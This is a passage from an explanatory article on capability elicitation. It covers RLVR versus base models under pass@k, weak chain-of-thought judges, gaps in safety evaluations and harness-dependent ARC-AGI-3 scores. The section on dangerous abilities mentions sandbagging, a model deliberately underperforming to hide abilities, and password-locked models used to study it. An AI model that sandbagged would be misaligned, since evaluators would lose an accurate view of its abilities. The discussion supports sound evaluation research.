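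The RLVR models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for a base model with 32 billion parameters than for its RLVR version. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

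Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR, as practised then, makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce but narrows their range. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on solutions written by that stronger model, solved more problems than its base model however many attempts both had.

Critics object that allowing many attempts rewards guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that when answers are numbers, success over many attempts partly reflects the growing chance of a lucky guess. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. For yes-or-no tasks such as web of lies and navigate, the many-samples test is useless, since ten random guesses almost always include the correct answer. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes counting a problem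 as solved only if at least a set share of the attempts is correct. This excludes most lucky guesses, but it also excludes the rare, genuine solutions that the dispute is about.

Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was guessing by reading its solutions to the hardest problems it solved. On GSM8K, there were 25 problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of them had at least one solution that was sound throughout. On AIME, five of six such problems had a sound solution. They found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that most correct answers in a manually checked sample used valid reasoning. These samples are small, but guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result.

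#### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude lucky answers by counting an attempt only if the answer was correct and a second language model approved the reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter RLVR model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

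The result depends on the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer unchanged. The judge that Wen and colleagues used approved 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges were no better at detecting the change. All three also accepted most solutions with the last quarter of the reasoning deleted.

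This seriously weakens the evidence for new reasoning ability but doesn't eliminate it. A judge that misses one wrong number might still reject an argument that makes no sense, and the stricter test's results did differ from pass@k on the older Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues used. Taşaltı and colleagues found an average difference of 19.7 points on that generation and only 4.1 on a newer one. They also found that letting models write longer solutions could raise the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by more than 50 points, so a length limit can be mistaken for a missing ability.

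Wen and colleagues also argue mathematically that RLVR favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share p of the model's solutions is sound. RLVR scores each solution by how far its reward exceeds the average for that problem, divided by the standard deviation σ. The expected score is then positive for sound reasoning, at (1 − p)(α − β)/σ, and negative for unsound reasoning, at −p(α − β)/σ. If α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and p is 0.1, the expected scores are about +1.42 and −0.16.

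The argument explains why training should make sound reasoning more frequent, but it does not show that training creates sound reasoning where there was none. If p is zero, the model never writes a sound solution, so training has none to reward. The argument is also weaker when p is very small, because it assumes that the model writes many solutions to each problem. Yue and colleagues used eight per problem in their training runs, and a solution with a 1% chance appears in only about 8% of such groups. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that solutions are lost because training can settle on a common wrong approach before the model has sampled the rare correct one.

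#### Where the dispute stands

Better sampling can achieve some of what RLVR does. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a procedure that repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer, guided by the probabilities the base model assigns to the text. With this procedure and no further training, the base model nearly matched RLVR's single-attempt accuracy on problems like those used in the RLVR training, and exceeded it on some other tasks. Wang and Zhou similarly found written solutions among PaLM 2's less probable outputs.

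Some evidence supports the other view. Wen and colleagues cite one group that reported gains from RLVR even with 1,024 attempts and another that found a different pattern on complex puzzles. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% in mathematics. However, a higher score alone fits either view, and this model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before the training began.

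The evidence suggests that RLVR mostly made existing abilities more reliable in the mathematics models of 2025. Most of the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training, so they are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

The value of an ability that appears once in 256 attempts depends on whether anyone can recognise the correct attempt. A student with no answer key gets only the model's single-attempt accuracy. A programmer with good tests can run all 256 attempts and keep the one that passes. An attacker trying to break into a computer can do the same, because they can see which attempt worked.

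### Dangerous abilities that look absent

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and a risky model can look safe if testers miss a method that would reveal such an ability. Suppose the web of lies task measured a dangerous ability. A tester who used only answer-only prompts would see Flan-PaLM with 62 billion parameters score at about chance, and might clear it for release. Anyone who later added three worked solutions to the prompt would get 90% accuracy with little effort.

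Testers who tried chain-of-thought prompting on a smaller model first would have been more likely to mistake an elicitation gap for missing capability. The method did not help the 8-billion-parameter model on web of lies, so they could reasonably have dropped it before testing larger models. On multistep arithmetic, even a trial at 62 billion parameters would have been misleading. Testers therefore need to try a method on large models even if it fails on small ones.

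Greenblatt and colleagues cite company documents from 2023 and 2024 in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind planned to include fine-tuning in their evaluations. Those plans are too old to show what the companies do now, and they do not specify which demonstrations to use. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for help with weapons and cyberattacks used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the evaluation's conclusion, because demonstrations from a weaker model often failed to recover the full hidden ability in their own tests.

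The problem gets worse as models improve, because human experts may be unable to write good demonstrations of an ability that exceeds their own. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it fails if the model almost never attempts the task properly. A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The password-locked models roughly imitate this, but Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a model that was really sandbagging might hide its abilities in more complicated ways.

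Testing cannot prove that a model lacks an ability under every possible method, so a safety test should try the methods that a determined user could use. If people can reach the model only through prompts, the test should cover the prompting, sampling and tools within that user's means. If the developer publishes the weights, the test should also include fine-tuning, because anyone with the weights can do it.

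Davidson and colleagues suggest starting protective measures at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. This safety buffer allows for methods that people discover after the test. The size of the buffer would be hard to choose from scores alone, since two models with similar answer-only scores on web of lies, one of the flat tasks, gained very different amounts from written steps.

Forecasts would give developers more time, but they can only look a limited distance ahead. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues can make predictions for models trained with up to about four times as much compute. For tasks on which models have already begun to improve, they put the figure at a thousand times, and they say that predictions that far ahead may be necessary where the stakes are high.

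### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

On the same day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a best score of 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see, remember and use. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games, and the model has to work out the rules and goal of each by playing, without instructions. People can solve every game, and the score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with them.

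ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features keep the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condense long conversations so the model can continue from earlier work.

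The table shows Astra's scores in per cent at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large, at 36 points, when both harnesses use the maximum. Effort made a large difference under the Standard harness and hardly any under the Provider Adapter. Even with effort set to "none", the Provider Adapter beat the best Standard result by 34 points.

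OpenAI had described the problem two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only past moves and short notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same.

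This seems like an elicitation gap because the weights were the same. OpenAI also trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task and runs them that way in its products, and people who play the games can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. On this view, the Standard harness kept the model from using a skill it had, much as answer-only prompting may have done in 2022.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* favours the other reading. The article says that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. ARC Prize also has a reason to keep the simpler test. It holds that a future AI with general, human-level intelligence should solve the games under those conditions, and a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.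 TNW points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

The "different system" argument is not the same here as it is for BBH. Written steps gave the 2022 models more computation for each answer, whereas the Provider Adapter added memory and used less computation. It needed 49% fewer tokens across the games that both harnesses solved, and the 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. Teaching is also a poor explanation, since neither harness is described as giving the model worked solutions.

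Other harnesses add more than memory. In PRO-LONG, for example, Astra could write and run programs, and it built its own maze solver and planner for one of the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its tests had no such tools. It now plans to publish both the Standard and Provider Adapter scores, each labeled with its test conditions. Readers can then see that Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes, and that it would have been a mistake to conclude that the model could not do the remaining 37.3%.
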